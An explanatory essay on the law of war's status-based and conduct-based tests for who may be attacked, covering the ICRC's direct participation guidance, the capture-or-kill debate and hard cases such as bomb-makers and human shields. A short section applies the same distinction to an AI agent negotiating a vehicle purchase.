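# Status-based and conduct-based criteria for treating someone as an adversary

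## What is the difference between judging by status and judging by conduct?

An adversary is a person against whom others may take steps that would be wrong against anyone else. Two common grounds for treating someone as an adversary are status, such as membership of the opposing side, and conduct, meaning what the person has done. International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, governs how parties fight armed conflicts and uses both grounds. Because a mistake in war can kill someone, states, courts and scholars have worked out in unusual detail when each ground applies.

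Judging by status and judging by conduct can give opposite results. Suppose that during a war between two states, an army cook who has hurt nobody is asleep in his barracks, while a farmer is ploughing his field. Last week the farmer, acting on his own, planted a bomb beside a military road, and it has since gone off, possibly killing several people. The enemy may lawfully attack the cook, but the soldiers who use the road may not attack the farmer, at least on the reading of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the neutral humanitarian organisation that states have charged with promoting the law of war.

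The cook is an adversary under a status-based criterion, which makes someone an adversary because they belong to a category, whatever they are doing at the time. Melzer (2009) explains in the ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* that members of a state's regular forces are not civilians, regardless of their individual behaviour or their job within the forces. The cook therefore remains exposed to attack, even while asleep, until he leaves active duty and returns to civilian life.

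Under a conduct-based criterion, someone is an adversary because of a specific act, and only in connection with that act. The farmer was open to attack while he laid his bomb, and on the way there and back if those journeys formed part of the same operation. Once he had put his equipment away and gone back to farming, he was again protected from attack, though the police may still arrest him for planting the bomb.

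Some fighters fit neither test well. A rebel group has no enlistment papers and often no uniforms, so its members may have no formal status to check, but they fight week after week, unlike a farmer who fights once. Melzer applies a functional criterion to them, which counts people as members if their continuous role in the group is to fight. The ICRC calls this role a "continuous combat function". Like a status test, this criterion leaves a person open to attack between operations, but the evidence that someone meets it comes largely from conduct.

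The three criteria give different answers even for people who do identical work. An enlisted army cook may lawfully be attacked. A cook who works for a catering firm under contract to the same army is ordinarily a civilian, though working next to soldiers makes him more likely to be killed in an attack on them. On Melzer's reasoning, a cook who feeds a rebel group is also a civilian, no matter how long he has done it, because his function involves no fighting.

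### The treaty rules

The cook's position and the farmer's both follow from the principle of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to always distinguish civilians from those who fight and to direct their operations only against military targets. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, states the principle in article 48 and sets out the categories in articles 43, 50 and 51.

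Article 43 defines a party's armed forces as all the organised forces, groups and units under a command that answers to that party for its subordinates' conduct. Their members, apart from medical staff and chaplains, are combatants, who have a right to take a direct part in hostilities. Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who is neither a member of those forces nor part of a *levée en masse*, the rare case in which the inhabitants of unoccupied territory spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader. There is no third category for people who seem too dangerous to be civilians but too irregular to be soldiers. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

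Article 51(3) introduces the conduct-based criterion by protecting civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". "Unless" makes a civilian's protection depend on behaviour. "For such time" limits how long protection is lost, so that one hostile act does not make a civilian a permanent target. "Direct" excludes people who help a war effort at a distance, such as by making ammunition or raising money. No treaty defines direct participation, and much of the later argument stems from the ICRC's attempt to define it with three tests, which concern the harm, its cause and its link to the conflict.

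Status therefore sets the rule in the treaty, and conduct creates the exceptions. Melzer describes two general presumptions. Members of the armed forces are legitimate targets unless they surrender or are otherwise out of the fight, and civilians are protected unless they take a direct part in hostilities. Conduct can change a soldier's position too, but only by giving protection and only in a few circumstances, which do not include being asleep.

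The line between the two categories is partly a compromise between states. According to the ICRC's online casebook on the law of war, powerful and well-equipped states wanted a strict definition that would make combatants easy to identify. Weaker states wanted to be able to use additional people and to keep fighting after an enemy had taken control of their territory, which is practically impossible if fighters must identify themselves all the time.

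All of this describes an international armed conflict, which is a conflict between states. A non-international armed conflict is between a government and an organised armed group, or between such groups. Riots and isolated acts of violence fall below the threshold for either and remain a matter for the police.

The difference matters in non-international conflicts because the law governing them does not use the word "combatant". According to the ICRC, this is mainly because states do not want to give anyone a right to fight them. Additional Protocol II, which covers civil wars, protects civilians with the same "unless and for such time" formula, but it leaves open who counts as a civilian on the rebel side. Melzer answers this with his functional criterion. He rejects the view that all rebels are civilians who take part in hostilities very often, because one party to the war would then have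 an army made up entirely of civilians.

By November 2008, 194 states were parties to the Geneva Conventions, but only 168 were parties to Protocol I and 164 to Protocol II. Customary law, which grows out of what states do from a sense of legal obligation, binds states outside the protocols to many of the same rules. According to the ICRC, the rules on the conduct of hostilities are mainly in Protocol I and in parallel customary rules that apply to both kinds of conflict. The ICRC's study of customary law lists the definition of a civilian and the rule in article 51(3) among the rules binding in both.

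### Open to attack, entitled to fight, guilty of a crime

The law of war separates three questions: whether an enemy may attack a person, whether that person has a right to fight, and whether he or she has committed a crime. A person can therefore be a lawful target without having done wrong.

The right to fight is an immunity from prosecution, which lawyers call the combatant privilege. A state that captures a soldier may not try him for killing enemy soldiers in battle within the rules, even though such killings would ordinarily be murder under domestic criminal law. The privilege covers only lawful acts of war, so a soldier who shoots prisoners can stand trial. The sleeping cook has the privilege too, even if his work never requires him to use it.

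The farmer does not have combatant immunity. IHL neither forbids civilians to take part in hostilities nor gives them a right to do so, and no international criminal tribunal's statute has made such participation a crime in itself. But IHL does not protect the farmer from prosecution in his own country's courts, or those of an occupying power, if the law they apply punishes what he did. He regained his protection from attack when he went back to his field, but he is still liable for the bomb. Soldiers or police may arrest him, and if he resists, they may use the force allowed by the ordinary standards of law enforcement and self-defence. A fighter in a rebel group is worse off than the farmer or a soldier, because he can be attacked for as long as he keeps his combat role and has no immunity afterwards.

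Whether someone may be attacked does not depend on guilt either. On Melzer's account, civilians whom an armed group forces to take part in hostilities may lose their protection, and so may children below the lawful recruitment age, though few people would call them culpable. Conversely, a civilian guard who summarily executes a prisoner commits a war crime but does not become a military target, because the killing is not part of the conduct of hostilities. Others may still use force to stop him under the rules that govern policing and the defence of others. Melzer explains that civilians lose protection because of military necessity, not as a punishment. An attack on someone who is taking part in hostilities is meant to deal with a present military threat, while courts judge past acts.

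This makes the case of the cook and the farmer less perverse than it first appears, since the rule on attack does not rank the two men by what they deserve. But the rule assumes that membership of an army is a good enough sign of military threat even when a particular member is unconscious, and that assumption must be defended separately.

### The ICRC's guidance and its standing

The lack of a treaty definition of direct participation mattered less when armies met on open battlefields and most civilians were far away. In his foreword to the guidance, Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the ICRC, listed the changes that had made it a bigger problem. Fighting had moved into towns, governments had handed military tasks to contractors and civilian staff, and people who took part in hostilities, including soldiers, were failing to distinguish themselves from the population around them. He also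 raised the old question of whether the same person can be a protected farmer by day and a target at night.

The ICRC and the TMC Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague, started an expert process to answer such questions. It ran from 2003 to 2008 and consisted of five informal meetings in The Hague and Geneva. Each included 40 to 50 lawyers from universities, armed forces, governments and non-governmental organisations, who spoke for themselves, not their employers. Melzer, a legal adviser at the ICRC, ran the process from 2004 and wrote the resulting text, which the ICRC adopted in February 2009 and published that May. The text contains ten recommendations, each with a commentary, on who is a civilian, what conduct makes a civilian lose protection, and how that loss works in practice.

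Kellenberger wrote that the guidance expresses only the ICRC's views, is not legally binding, and is meant to interpret the existing rules, not change them. Only states can make binding rules here, by treaty or custom, and only a competent court or the states acting together can give a binding interpretation. The guidance is not presented as the majority view of the experts. Melzer's footnotes record their disagreements, the sharpest of which was over whether soldiers may kill a legitimate target they could safely capture. The ten recommendations cover only the conduct of hostilities and do not settle how a captor must treat someone after capture.

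So a statement that the farmer "may not be attacked" rests on the treaty rule that a civilian loses protection only while he takes a direct part in hostilities. It also rests, less firmly, on the ICRC's account of when that participation starts and stops, which a government's lawyers are free to reject.

Some lawyers soon rejected parts of the guidance. In 2010 the *New York University Journal of International Law and Politics* published four critiques and a reply from Melzer. Kenneth Watkin wrote about membership of armed groups, Michael Schmitt about the three tests for direct participation, and Bill Boothby about how long the loss of protection lasts. W. Hays Parks attacked the recommendation that limits how much force soldiers may use even against a legitimate target. The exchange is still a good guide to the disagreement because the critics challenged separate parts of the guidance and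 Melzer had to defend each one.

### The same question for an AI system

People also use AI systems in contests, such as bargaining over a price, preparing one side of a lawsuit or guarding a computer network. Nobody in these contests has a licence to attack anyone in the military sense. The system must still decide how to treat the person on the other side, and whether being an opponent is reason enough to treat that person differently.

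Suppose a buyer asks an AI agent to negotiate for a second-hand lorry. The buyer is the agent's principal, meaning someone whose instructions an AI gives weight to and on whose behalf it acts. The seller, the mechanic who serviced the lorry and a rival bidder are all non-principals, a term that covers anyone else the AI deals with or affects. Being a non-principal means only that the agent does not act for that person, and most non-principals are not anyone's adversary.

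The seller will still dislike much of what the agent does, which may include opening with a low offer, pointing out the rust, or walking away. These are ordinary contest moves, meaning lawful steps that anyone in a contest must expect, as a witness must expect cross-examination and a firm must expect lower bids from competitors. The agent can make them without first finding that the seller has done anything wrong.

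Now suppose the seller produces a forged service record. The agent might stop relying on the seller's word, report the listing to the sales platform or block further messages. These defensive measures are lawful, but an AI would not take them against someone who had done nothing wrong. Under a conduct-based criterion, the agent may take them because of the forgery, and only in connection with it. Under a status-based criterion, the seller was an adversary from the first message for being the other party to the sale, and the mechanic might be one too for having worked on the seller's side.

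To decide when and how an AI may act against a person in a contest, we have to settle whether being on the other side is ever enough, and how long a hostile act counts against them after it has ended.

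## Why may a soldier be attacked while doing nothing hostile?

In a war between states, a person may lawfully be attacked for belonging to the enemy's armed forces, but not merely for belonging to the enemy nation. A sleeping army cook is therefore a lawful target even if he has never fired a shot. The rule is harder to justify in every case than to state, and lawyers still disagree about whether it lets soldiers kill an enemy whom they could just as easily capture.

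### Joining and leaving the armed forces

A state's own law generally determines who belongs to its regular forces. Melzer writes that a person becomes a member when formally integrated into a permanent unit with its own uniforms, insignia and equipment. Police officers and border guards become members in the same way if the state incorporates their armed units into its forces.

A soldier need not be doing anything hostile at the time to be lawfully attacked. In 1993 Bosnian Serb soldiers fired mortar rounds at Bosnian soldiers who were playing football on a neighbourhood pitch, killing and injuring civilian spectators. An international tribunal later found the Bosnian Serb commanders guilty of harming the civilians but, as Blum (2010) points out in *The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers*, found nothing unlawful in targeting the players.

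A soldier who changes into jeans remains a target because the uniform is only evidence of his membership in the armed forces. If the enemy captures him, he may lose the combatant privilege and the right to be treated as a prisoner of war, as may spies and other combatants who hide among civilians. Hiding does not make them civilians. Melzer, discussing irregular units that fight for a state, explains that giving fighters the stronger protection of civilians merely because they failed to distinguish themselves from civilians would contradict the logic of distinction.

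A soldier can stop being a target by returning to civilian life, either through a full discharge or as a reservist whom the army has stood down. A weekend at home is not enough. Blum thinks that soldiers on leave are "probably" lawful targets. She quotes Yoram Dinstein, a scholar of the law of war, who holds that the enemy can attack ordinary combatants wherever they are, in or out of uniform, "even when they are not on active duty". Taken literally, that last phrase would also cover stood-down reservists, whom Melzer considers civilians until the army calls them back.

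So if the rule is meant to pick out dangerous people, it is both too broad and too narrow. It covers a cook who will never fight, and it leaves out a trained gunner in the reserves who may be back with his unit next month.

### Soldiers who are out of the fight

Medical staff and chaplains wear the uniform, but the enemy may not attack them unless they commit hostile or harmful acts outside their medical or religious role.

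Any other soldier gains protection by becoming *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". The ICRC casebook gives three ways this can happen. The soldier may be in the power of the enemy, may clearly express an intention to surrender, or may be unconscious or otherwise incapacitated by wounds or sickness and so unable to defend himself. In each case he must also abstain from any hostile act and not try to escape, so a prisoner who grabs a guard's rifle loses this protection.

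The exception is narrow, and a retreat does not count as a surrender. In 1991 American forces bombarded a convoy of Iraqi troops withdrawing from Kuwait, on a road reporters later called the Highway of Death. Some officers were reportedly sickened by what they saw, but on Blum's account of the existing law, retreating soldiers are legitimate targets. Attackers do not have to warn enemy soldiers or invite them to surrender, but they may not deny quarter, which means refusing to spare those who give up.

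It can be hard to tell when a wound protects a soldier from attack, since many wounded soldiers can still shoot. The US Department of Defense's manual on the law of war protects those who are "wholly disabled" from fighting. But *Hors De Combat*, an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy, points out that neither the manual nor the 1863 army code it cites for the phrase defines it. It is unclear how the standard applies to a soldier who cannot walk but has a working rifle beside him.

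### The case for a status rule

A soldier can recognize a uniform from a distance but cannot tell what the person wearing it intends. Blum, a critic of the status rule, grants that its obvious advantage is sparing soldiers the burdensome and dangerous work of assessing each target individually. This is why the law lets soldiers use lethal force as a first resort against identified enemy fighters, though it would be outrageous for a police officer to act this way. Corn, Blank and colleagues (2013) describe this authority in *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule*.

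Membership in the armed forces is also a better sign of danger than it may seem, because soldiers act under orders. An officer can order a cook to fight tomorrow. The enemy will rarely know a soldier's current job and cannot rely on it staying the same.

The rule applies equally to volunteers and conscripts, to the armies of democracies and dictatorships, and to both sides of a war, whichever has the just cause. A conscript defending his country against an invader is therefore as lawful a target as the invader, which is hard to accept. But each government normally believes that its own cause is just. If only soldiers on the unjust side were lawful targets, both armies would claim the right to kill and neither would admit to being a target.

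The most important argument concerns civilians. Blum describes the law as a trade in which soldiers receive the right to fight and accept the risk of being killed, while civilians stay out of the fighting and receive immunity from deliberate attack. According to the Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks and Direct Participation in Hostilities*, Parks, an American military lawyer and critic of the ICRC's guidance, argued that soldiers can be obliged to spare civilians only if civilians are obliged not to use their protected status as cover for hostile acts.

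Under the law, whether someone may be deliberately attacked depends on their category, not on how much they add to the enemy's strength. An engineer who designs missiles matters more to a war than an army cook does, but he may not be deliberately attacked at home because he is a civilian. If contribution were the test, many civilians would lose this protection. Protecting them by category involves leaving harmless soldiers open to attack.

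### The naked soldier

In his memoir *Good-bye to All That* (1929), Robert Graves raised the question of whether soldiers may shoot an enemy who has stripped and gone swimming in a lake. The philosopher Michael Walzer took it up in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). In Blum's summary, Walzer is uncomfortable but answers with an unequivocal yes. His discomfort is easy to share, because without a uniform and rifle the soldier looks like any other man in the water, even though undressing doesn't change his legal position.

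Blum thinks the law should change. She argues from military necessity, the principle that allows the parties to use whatever lawful force they need to achieve their goals. She doubts that killing ordinary soldiers does as much to win modern wars as it once did. Armed forces have also become more civilian in character, and some now have the technology to tell one enemy from another. If killing as many enemy soldiers as possible is neither necessary nor sufficient to end a war, she argues, necessity can no longer easily justify a general permission to do it.

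She proposes two amendments. The first, a threat test, would change who may be targeted. Soldiers would still be presumed to be targets, but a soldier who posed no threat could not be attacked, just as a civilian loses protection when he takes a direct part in hostilities. The second, a test of least harmful means, would limit what may be done to a target by requiring attackers to capture or disable an enemy instead of killing him wherever feasible.

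Blum concedes that the greatest difficulty with such rules is whether armies could manage them, since finer distinctions would make decisions, training and monitoring more demanding. She answers that armies already make individual judgements. Where fighters and civilians live side by side, a careful army has to work out who each person is and what role he plays, and it could use the same capabilities to tell threatening soldiers from harmless ones.

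This answer is only partly convincing. A man's status as a soldier usually stays the same from one week to the next, but whether he is a threat depends on what he is going to do and how far ahead the attacker has to look. An infantryman who is asleep at midnight may attack at dawn. If a threat several hours away counts, the threat test will spare very few soldiers, but if only the next few minutes count, no army could bomb a barracks. There is a stronger case for sparing a cook, but only if the attackers can tell him apart from the other sleeping men.

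### Must soldiers capture an enemy if they can?

Blum's second amendment resembles a rule that the ICRC proposed a year earlier. Under Part IX of the ICRC's guidance, the force that soldiers use against a lawful target "must not exceed what is actually necessary to accomplish a legitimate military purpose". The guidance is non-binding, and Blum wanted to make the limit a legal obligation, written into the rules that armies give their troops.

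Melzer argues in support of Part IX that although the treaties leave certain people unprotected from attack, they do not thereby grant a right to kill them "without further considerations". The lack of such a right does not create a duty to capture in all circumstances either. Apart from banning some weapons and methods, such as poison and treachery, the treaties do not regulate how much force an attacker may use against a lawful target. Melzer fills this gap with two general principles, military necessity and humanity. Military necessity, as the British military manual defines it, permits only the force required to make the enemy submit as early as possible and with the least expenditure of life and resources. Humanity forbids suffering, injury or destruction that is not actually necessary for a legitimate military purpose.

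He expects these principles to add little in a large battle, but they matter more where an army controls the area. Suppose an unarmed civilian in a restaurant uses a mobile phone to pass targeting information to an attacking air force. The civilian is probably taking a direct part in hostilities, and so may be attacked. But if the restaurant is in territory that the opposing side firmly controls, its soldiers may be able to arrest him without added risk to themselves or bystanders.

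Melzer's view has some judicial support. In 2006 Israel's High Court of Justice held that soldiers may not attack a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities if they can use less harmful means. It added that soldiers need not attempt an arrest when the risk to their lives is too great, and that arrest might be especially practical under military occupation. The judgment concerned civilians, so it does not establish that the same limit protects an enemy soldier.

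Some of the experts whom the ICRC consulted thought that lethal force was lawful only if capture was impossible, while others insisted that there was no duty to capture at all. But Melzer records that nobody in the meetings claimed that soldiers must accept extra risk to save an enemy's life, or that they may lawfully kill where there is manifestly no military need. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the tone of the later argument suggests.

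Parks set that tone with his 2010 article, subtitled "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect". He had taken part in most of the ICRC's consultations but withdrew his support. His main legal objection, as the Lieber Institute presents it, is that the status rule already accounts for necessity. Once an attacker has established that someone is a combatant, or a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities, the law presumes that attacking that person is necessary, and no second test applies. Parks also saw the influence of human rights law and police rules in Part IX, and he thought these should play no part in deciding whom soldiers may attack.

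Parks also argued that article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, which requires an attack to offer a "definite military advantage", covers only objects, such as bridges and factories. The article's wording supports him. The objection barely affects Part IX as published, because the final text relies on necessity and humanity and does not cite the article. Earlier drafts apparently did, and Parks may be the reason for the change.

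His practical objection is harder to answer. He knew a great deal about ballistics and wounds, and he argued that rifle bullets often fail to kill, or even stop, the person they hit. Soldiers usually need overwhelming force to be sure of putting an enemy out of action, and a soldier who pauses to consider using less may be killed in the meantime.

Goodman (2013), a law professor at New York University, tried to give the limit a firmer legal basis in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*. He accepts that armies have a right to kill enemy combatants but argues that the right ends where killing is manifestly unnecessary. In one of his examples, special forces find an enemy commander in the shower, with his back turned and unaware of them. They could easily seize him, but they shoot him in the back of the head. In another, a fighter is trapped at the bottom of a well with a handgun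 but no food or rope. The platoon that finds him has time to spare, but it drops three grenades on him.

Such cases are rare in a pitched battle, but they matter to Goodman because attackers could kill for reasons unrelated to the fighting if the law gave them a free choice. A government might prefer to kill an enemy because a prisoner would embarrass it abroad or because it had nowhere to hold him. Goodman quotes the journalist Daniel Klaidman's reporting that the Obama administration's difficulty in detaining terrorism suspects created "perverse incentives" to kill or release them instead of capturing them.

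Goodman relies on two articles of Protocol I. Article 35 prohibits methods of warfare that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, which he reads as covering needless killing. Article 41 protects soldiers who are *hors de combat*, and he argues that this includes anyone who is completely defenceless and at the enemy's mercy, even before the enemy has captured him.

Most of the criticism concerned Goodman's reading of article 35. Opinio Juris' *A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to Capture* (2013) re-examined a passage by the scholar Meyrowitz that Goodman had cited in support. The passage concerns weapons that disable a soldier and then inevitably cause him to die of his wounds after the battle, so it does not bear on the choice between shooting and capturing. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller claimed that no scholar read article 35 as Goodman did. Goodman called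 that claim extravagant in *Goodman Responds to Heller on Capture v. Kill* (2013). Schmitt's reply, *Wound, capture, or kill* (2013), appeared in the same journal volume as Goodman's article and described the obligation as "purported".

Part of the dispute is about history. Jean Pictet, a former vice-president of the ICRC, had written that soldiers should capture an enemy if they can, wound him if they cannot capture him, and kill him only if neither will do. According to Goodman, Parks and Schmitt treated this as Pictet's own idea, which others had flatly rejected in the 1970s. Goodman answered with documents from the 1973 and 1974 negotiations that he thought other scholars had neglected. Ohlin (2013) asks in the subtitle of *The Capture-Kill Debate* whether this is "lost legislative history or revisionist history".

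Article 41 seems a better basis for Goodman's case than article 35. Article 35 bans methods "of a nature to" cause needless suffering, which describes poisoned weapons more naturally than one soldier's decision to fire an ordinary bullet. Article 41 already protects a person "in the power of" the enemy, and the commander in the shower is in the soldiers' power in any ordinary sense. He cannot save himself by surrendering, because he does not know the soldiers are there. Parks's warning about hesitation carries little weight here, since the soldiers have time and control, but it carries much more against a general rule, because soldiers coming through a door rarely know at once which kind of case they are in.

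The broader dispute is over whether necessity limits force only when states write the rules, or also each time a soldier attacks. The British definition supports Melzer's view, since it limits soldiers to the force they need even when no other rule forbids more. But no settled rule requires soldiers to capture an enemy whenever they can. The Lieber Institute describes "a truce of sorts" over direct participation, with Part IX among the likely exceptions. *Targeted Capture* (Greenawalt, 2018) was still offering new arguments for a duty to use less restrictive means.

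Except for Blum's threat test, these proposals leave the general status rule in place. Melzer and Goodman both accept that soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the armed forces, and argue about how much force may be used against them. Their opponents Corn and colleagues reject a duty to capture but also accept limits, finding virtually no disagreement that the authority to use deadly force ends once an enemy is *hors de combat*. Status can therefore determine whom a soldier may attack but leave open how much force he may use.

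## What must a civilian do to lose protection from attack?

A civilian who shoots at soldiers plainly takes a direct part in hostilities and loses protection from attack, while one who pays taxes to a government at war does not. Harder cases between these two include transporting ammunition, building bombs and telling an army where its enemy is.

Under the ICRC's guidance, an act must pass three tests for a civilian to lose protection from attack. It must be likely to do a certain kind of harm (threshold of harm), cause that harm closely enough (direct causation), and be designed to support one party to the conflict by harming another (belligerent nexus).

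### Deciding by example

Before the guidance, armies and courts mostly answered the question with examples. Schmitt (2010), in *Deconstructing Direct Participation in Hostilities*, thought this came close to saying that you know direct participation when you see it. Under the British military manual, civilians who man an anti-aircraft gun or sabotage military installations are taking a direct part in hostilities, while those who work in munitions factories or drive military transport vehicles are not. A 2007 American naval handbook adds that lookouts, guards and intelligence agents may be taking a direct part, and leaves soldiers to judge honestly whether someone is doing so from the person's behaviour, location and clothing.

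In 2008 appeal judges at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia drew up their own lists of direct and indirect participation in hostilities. They counted transporting weapons close to combat as direct participation, but transporting arms and munitions in general as indirect. A civilian could also gather and pass on military information without losing protection, unless it was for an army's immediate use. The judges reasoned that if all support for military operations counted as direct participation, the principle of distinction would become meaningless.

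Lists are little help with cases they omit, and they can conflict. A civilian who drives an army lorry full of shells towards a battle is taking a direct part in hostilities according to the tribunal, but apparently not according to the British manual.

At their first meeting, in 2003, the ICRC's experts quickly agreed that attacking soldiers and sabotaging supply lines counted as direct participation in hostilities, and that working in a canteen or a munitions factory did not. They disagreed about a civilian driving an ammunition lorry in a combat zone. Everyone agreed that the enemy could attack the lorry. Some thought that the enemy could also attack the driver, even when he was away from it, while others thought that he kept all his protection.

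That argument convinced the group that it needed criteria. Some experts proposed the person's intention to harm the enemy, but others objected that soldiers can hardly discern intentions in combat. Nearness to the front line seemed a poor guide because modern weapons can strike from far away. The experts also considered how much the army controlled the civilian's actions, but rejected this criterion partly because it left out civilians who act on their own. More of them, though not all, supported considering how critical the act was to the use of violence. The three tests grew out of these discussions.

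### Threshold of harm

To meet this test, an act must be likely either to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that the law protects from attack. Melzer takes "likely" to cover any harm reasonably expected in the circumstances, so the harm need not happen. Schmitt agrees, because it would be absurd to say that a civilian who shoots at a soldier and misses is not taking part in hostilities.

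Military harm counts however slight, and it need not involve violence. Melzer says civilians can reach the threshold by tapping the telephones of the enemy's high command, clearing enemy mines, or guarding captured soldiers so that their own side cannot free them. Some of the experts feared that soldiers might read such a broad test as permission to kill civilians without military need. Melzer answers that Part IX limits the use of force. An army that adopts his test of harm but rejects Part IX, as Parks does, therefore drops the safeguard meant to go with it.

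A civilian who refuses to serve as an informant, scout or lookout does not reach the threshold of harm, whatever the reason for refusing, because failing to help an army is not the same as harming it.

An act that does no military harm meets the threshold only if it causes death, injury or destruction. Sniping at civilians and shelling a residential district both meet it. Cutting off a town's water, seizing its cars or deporting its inhabitants does not, unless the act also does military harm. Melzer accepts that such acts can have serious consequences and may violate the law of war, but does not think they cause the kind of harm that makes up hostilities.

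Schmitt thinks this is too narrow. Melzer requires violence when an act harms civilians but not when it harms an army, and Schmitt sees no reason for the difference. He would include any act that harms protected people if it is part of a party's war strategy, as deportations may be, or clearly relates to the fighting. His main example is taking hostages to force an army to release prisoners or withdraw its troops. The experts discussed hostage-taking at several meetings without agreeing. Melzer does not consider it part of the conduct of hostilities.

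An earlier draft of the guidance went further and excluded harm to anyone under the attacker's effective control. Schmitt was glad that the ICRC dropped this limit. Large-scale killing of civilians typically takes place on territory that the killers control, and under the draft, soldiers trying to stop it would have had to rely on the strict rules about defending others. But much of the limit remains in the final text, under belligerent nexus, which is why a guard who executes a prisoner does not become a military target.

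Schmitt objects mainly that the test covers only harm to one side and not benefit to the other. He argues that strengthening one army usually weakens its opponent, and that the strengthening can matter more. When Iraqi insurgents developed simple roadside bombs, they changed the course of the war and forced the American-led coalition to spend heavily on countermeasures. He also imagines civilians who build defences at a base certain to be attacked, or who repair a bombed runway so aircraft can take off again. Their work plainly helps one side, but it is harder to trace to any particular harm to the other. Schmitt would let benefit satisfy the threshold and rely on the requirement of direct causation to exclude remote contributions.

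The guidance offers two grounds for resisting this. Treaties describe hostilities as ways of "injuring the enemy", a phrase that fits harm better than help. Melzer also defines military harm broadly enough to include much of what Schmitt calls benefit. He counts clearing the enemy's mines, for example, which helps one's own side as much as it hurts the other. He treats airport repair as part of the general war effort only when it happens "outside the context of concrete military operations", so civilians who repair a runway for tonight's raid might well be taking a direct part in hostilities on his own tests. The disagreement over harm and benefit therefore affects few cases by itself. It matters more when combined with the requirement of direct causation, because an act that clearly benefits one side may harm the other only several steps later.

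### Direct causation

Almost everyone in a country at war contributes to the war in some way. Melzer separates the conduct of hostilities from the general war effort, which includes designing, making and shipping weapons, and from activities that sustain the war, such as political propaganda, banking and growing food. Work of the last two kinds may be indispensable to victory, but it only builds or maintains a capacity for harm that someone else has to use.

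Melzer draws this line by requiring that the harm come about "in one causal step". Supplying an army with fuel or money does not meet this requirement, nor does researching, designing or making its weapons. The experts generally thought that weapons scientists kept their protection, which is consistent with the case of the missile engineer at home. Some doubted whether this could hold in extreme cases, such as the nuclear weapons experts of the Second World War, whose knowledge might have decided the war's outcome.

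An act can be indispensable to the harm without causing it directly. For example, a civilian who provides food to an army is not taking a direct part in hostilities, even though the army cannot fight without it. A direct act also need not be indispensable. If several lookouts watch the road during an ambush, each is taking a direct part, even if the ambush would have gone just as well with one fewer. An unbroken chain of events from the act to the harm is also not enough to make the act direct.

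Nearness in time or place is only an indication that a civilian has caused harm directly. A farmer who plants a bomb beside a military road directly causes the harm even if the bomb explodes days later, and so does someone who launches a remote-controlled missile from far away. A civilian cook who brings hot meals to soldiers under fire is close to the fighting, but he contributes only indirectly to the harm they do.

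The one-step rule would leave out many people who are obviously taking part in an attack. Melzer's example is a drone strike, which may involve a commander and people who fly the aircraft, mark the target, collect data, control the missiles and pass on orders. Few of their acts, taken alone, would directly cause harm. He therefore adds that an act also qualifies if it is an integral part of a concrete and coordinated tactical operation that directly causes the harm. By the same reasoning, someone who trains recruits loses civilian protection if the training is for a particular attack, but not if it is general.

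The integral-part rule also settles most of the argument about the ammunition lorry. A civilian who delivers shells to guns firing at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part in the fighting, but one who drives the same shells from a factory to a port, for shipment to a distant storehouse, is too far removed from their use. The enemy may still attack the second lorry, but must take the driver's probable death into account under the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. In 2007 an American military commission applied similar reasoning to Salim Hamdan, who had been captured while driving two surface-to-air missiles towards a battle in Afghanistan. It found that he had taken a direct part, citing how close he was to the fighting in time and place.

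#### The one-step rule

Schmitt argues that Melzer cannot have meant the one-step rule literally. Gathering tactical intelligence on a battlefield is undeniably direct participation, yet analysts may have to combine the information with other reports and send it to the troops before anyone is harmed. Schmitt also says the guidance gives no legal justification for the rule. He thinks that having to add a clause about integral parts shows how weak the rule is, and that this clause should have been the whole test, for people acting alone as well as for groups.

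He seems right that the one-step rule covers few people by itself. In the drone strike, it covers perhaps only the person who fires the missile, and the others count only under the integral-part rule. But abandoning the one-step rule would not settle the hard cases, because people would still disagree about what an act must be an integral part of. Melzer requires a concrete operation, while Schmitt would accept a type of operation if it is nearly certain to happen soon. Someone who shows a recruit how to use a suicide vest may not know the target or the date, but knows that an attack is close, since bombers usually receive such training just beforehand. Schmitt would treat this trainer as a direct participant, and Melzer would do so only if the training was for a predetermined attack.

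#### The bomb-maker

The same difference determines whether a civilian loses protection by making improvised explosive devices, the home-made bombs that insurgents plant along roads. Melzer holds that planting or detonating such a bomb causes the harm directly, but that assembling or storing it in a workshop, or buying and smuggling its parts, does not.

Schmitt replies that few states would hesitate to attack people they found assembling a bomb. Insurgents plant bombs in secret, so the workshop may be the only place where an army can stop them. He distinguishes the bomb-maker from a munitions worker, whose factory is far from the battlefield and who does not know how, where or when anyone will use the ammunition. According to Schmitt, nearly all the experts who had military experience or served governments involved in combat agreed with him.

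The guidance is less absolute about this than its example suggests. Melzer notes that the experts disagreed over whether making improvised bombs could count as preparation for a concrete operation rather than only building capacity. Elsewhere he accepts that preparing weapons for a specific hostile act almost certainly counts as part of that act. So a man who builds a bomb to attack tomorrow's convoy would probably lose his protection, but one who builds ten bombs for whoever comes to collect them would keep it.

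That result is hard to explain to the soldiers on the road, because the second man's bombs may kill more of them. Schmitt's rule avoids this result, but it requires soldiers to judge whether an attack is almost certain, near enough and soon enough. These are matters of degree, and an army that has been losing men to roadside bombs has a strong incentive to apply them loosely.

#### Human shields

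Schmitt considers human shields the weakest example in the guidance. A voluntary human shield is a civilian who chooses to stand beside a military target to deter an attack. Melzer distinguishes shields who physically get in the way from those who create only a legal obstacle. At one meeting, the experts discussed a woman who spread her robe in front of two fighters so they could shoot from behind her. She could well be taking a direct part in hostilities. Civilians who gather on a bridge to deter a bomber make the attack harder to justify, because their deaths might be disproportionate, but the pilot can still hit the bridge. Melzer considers their effect on the attack indirect.

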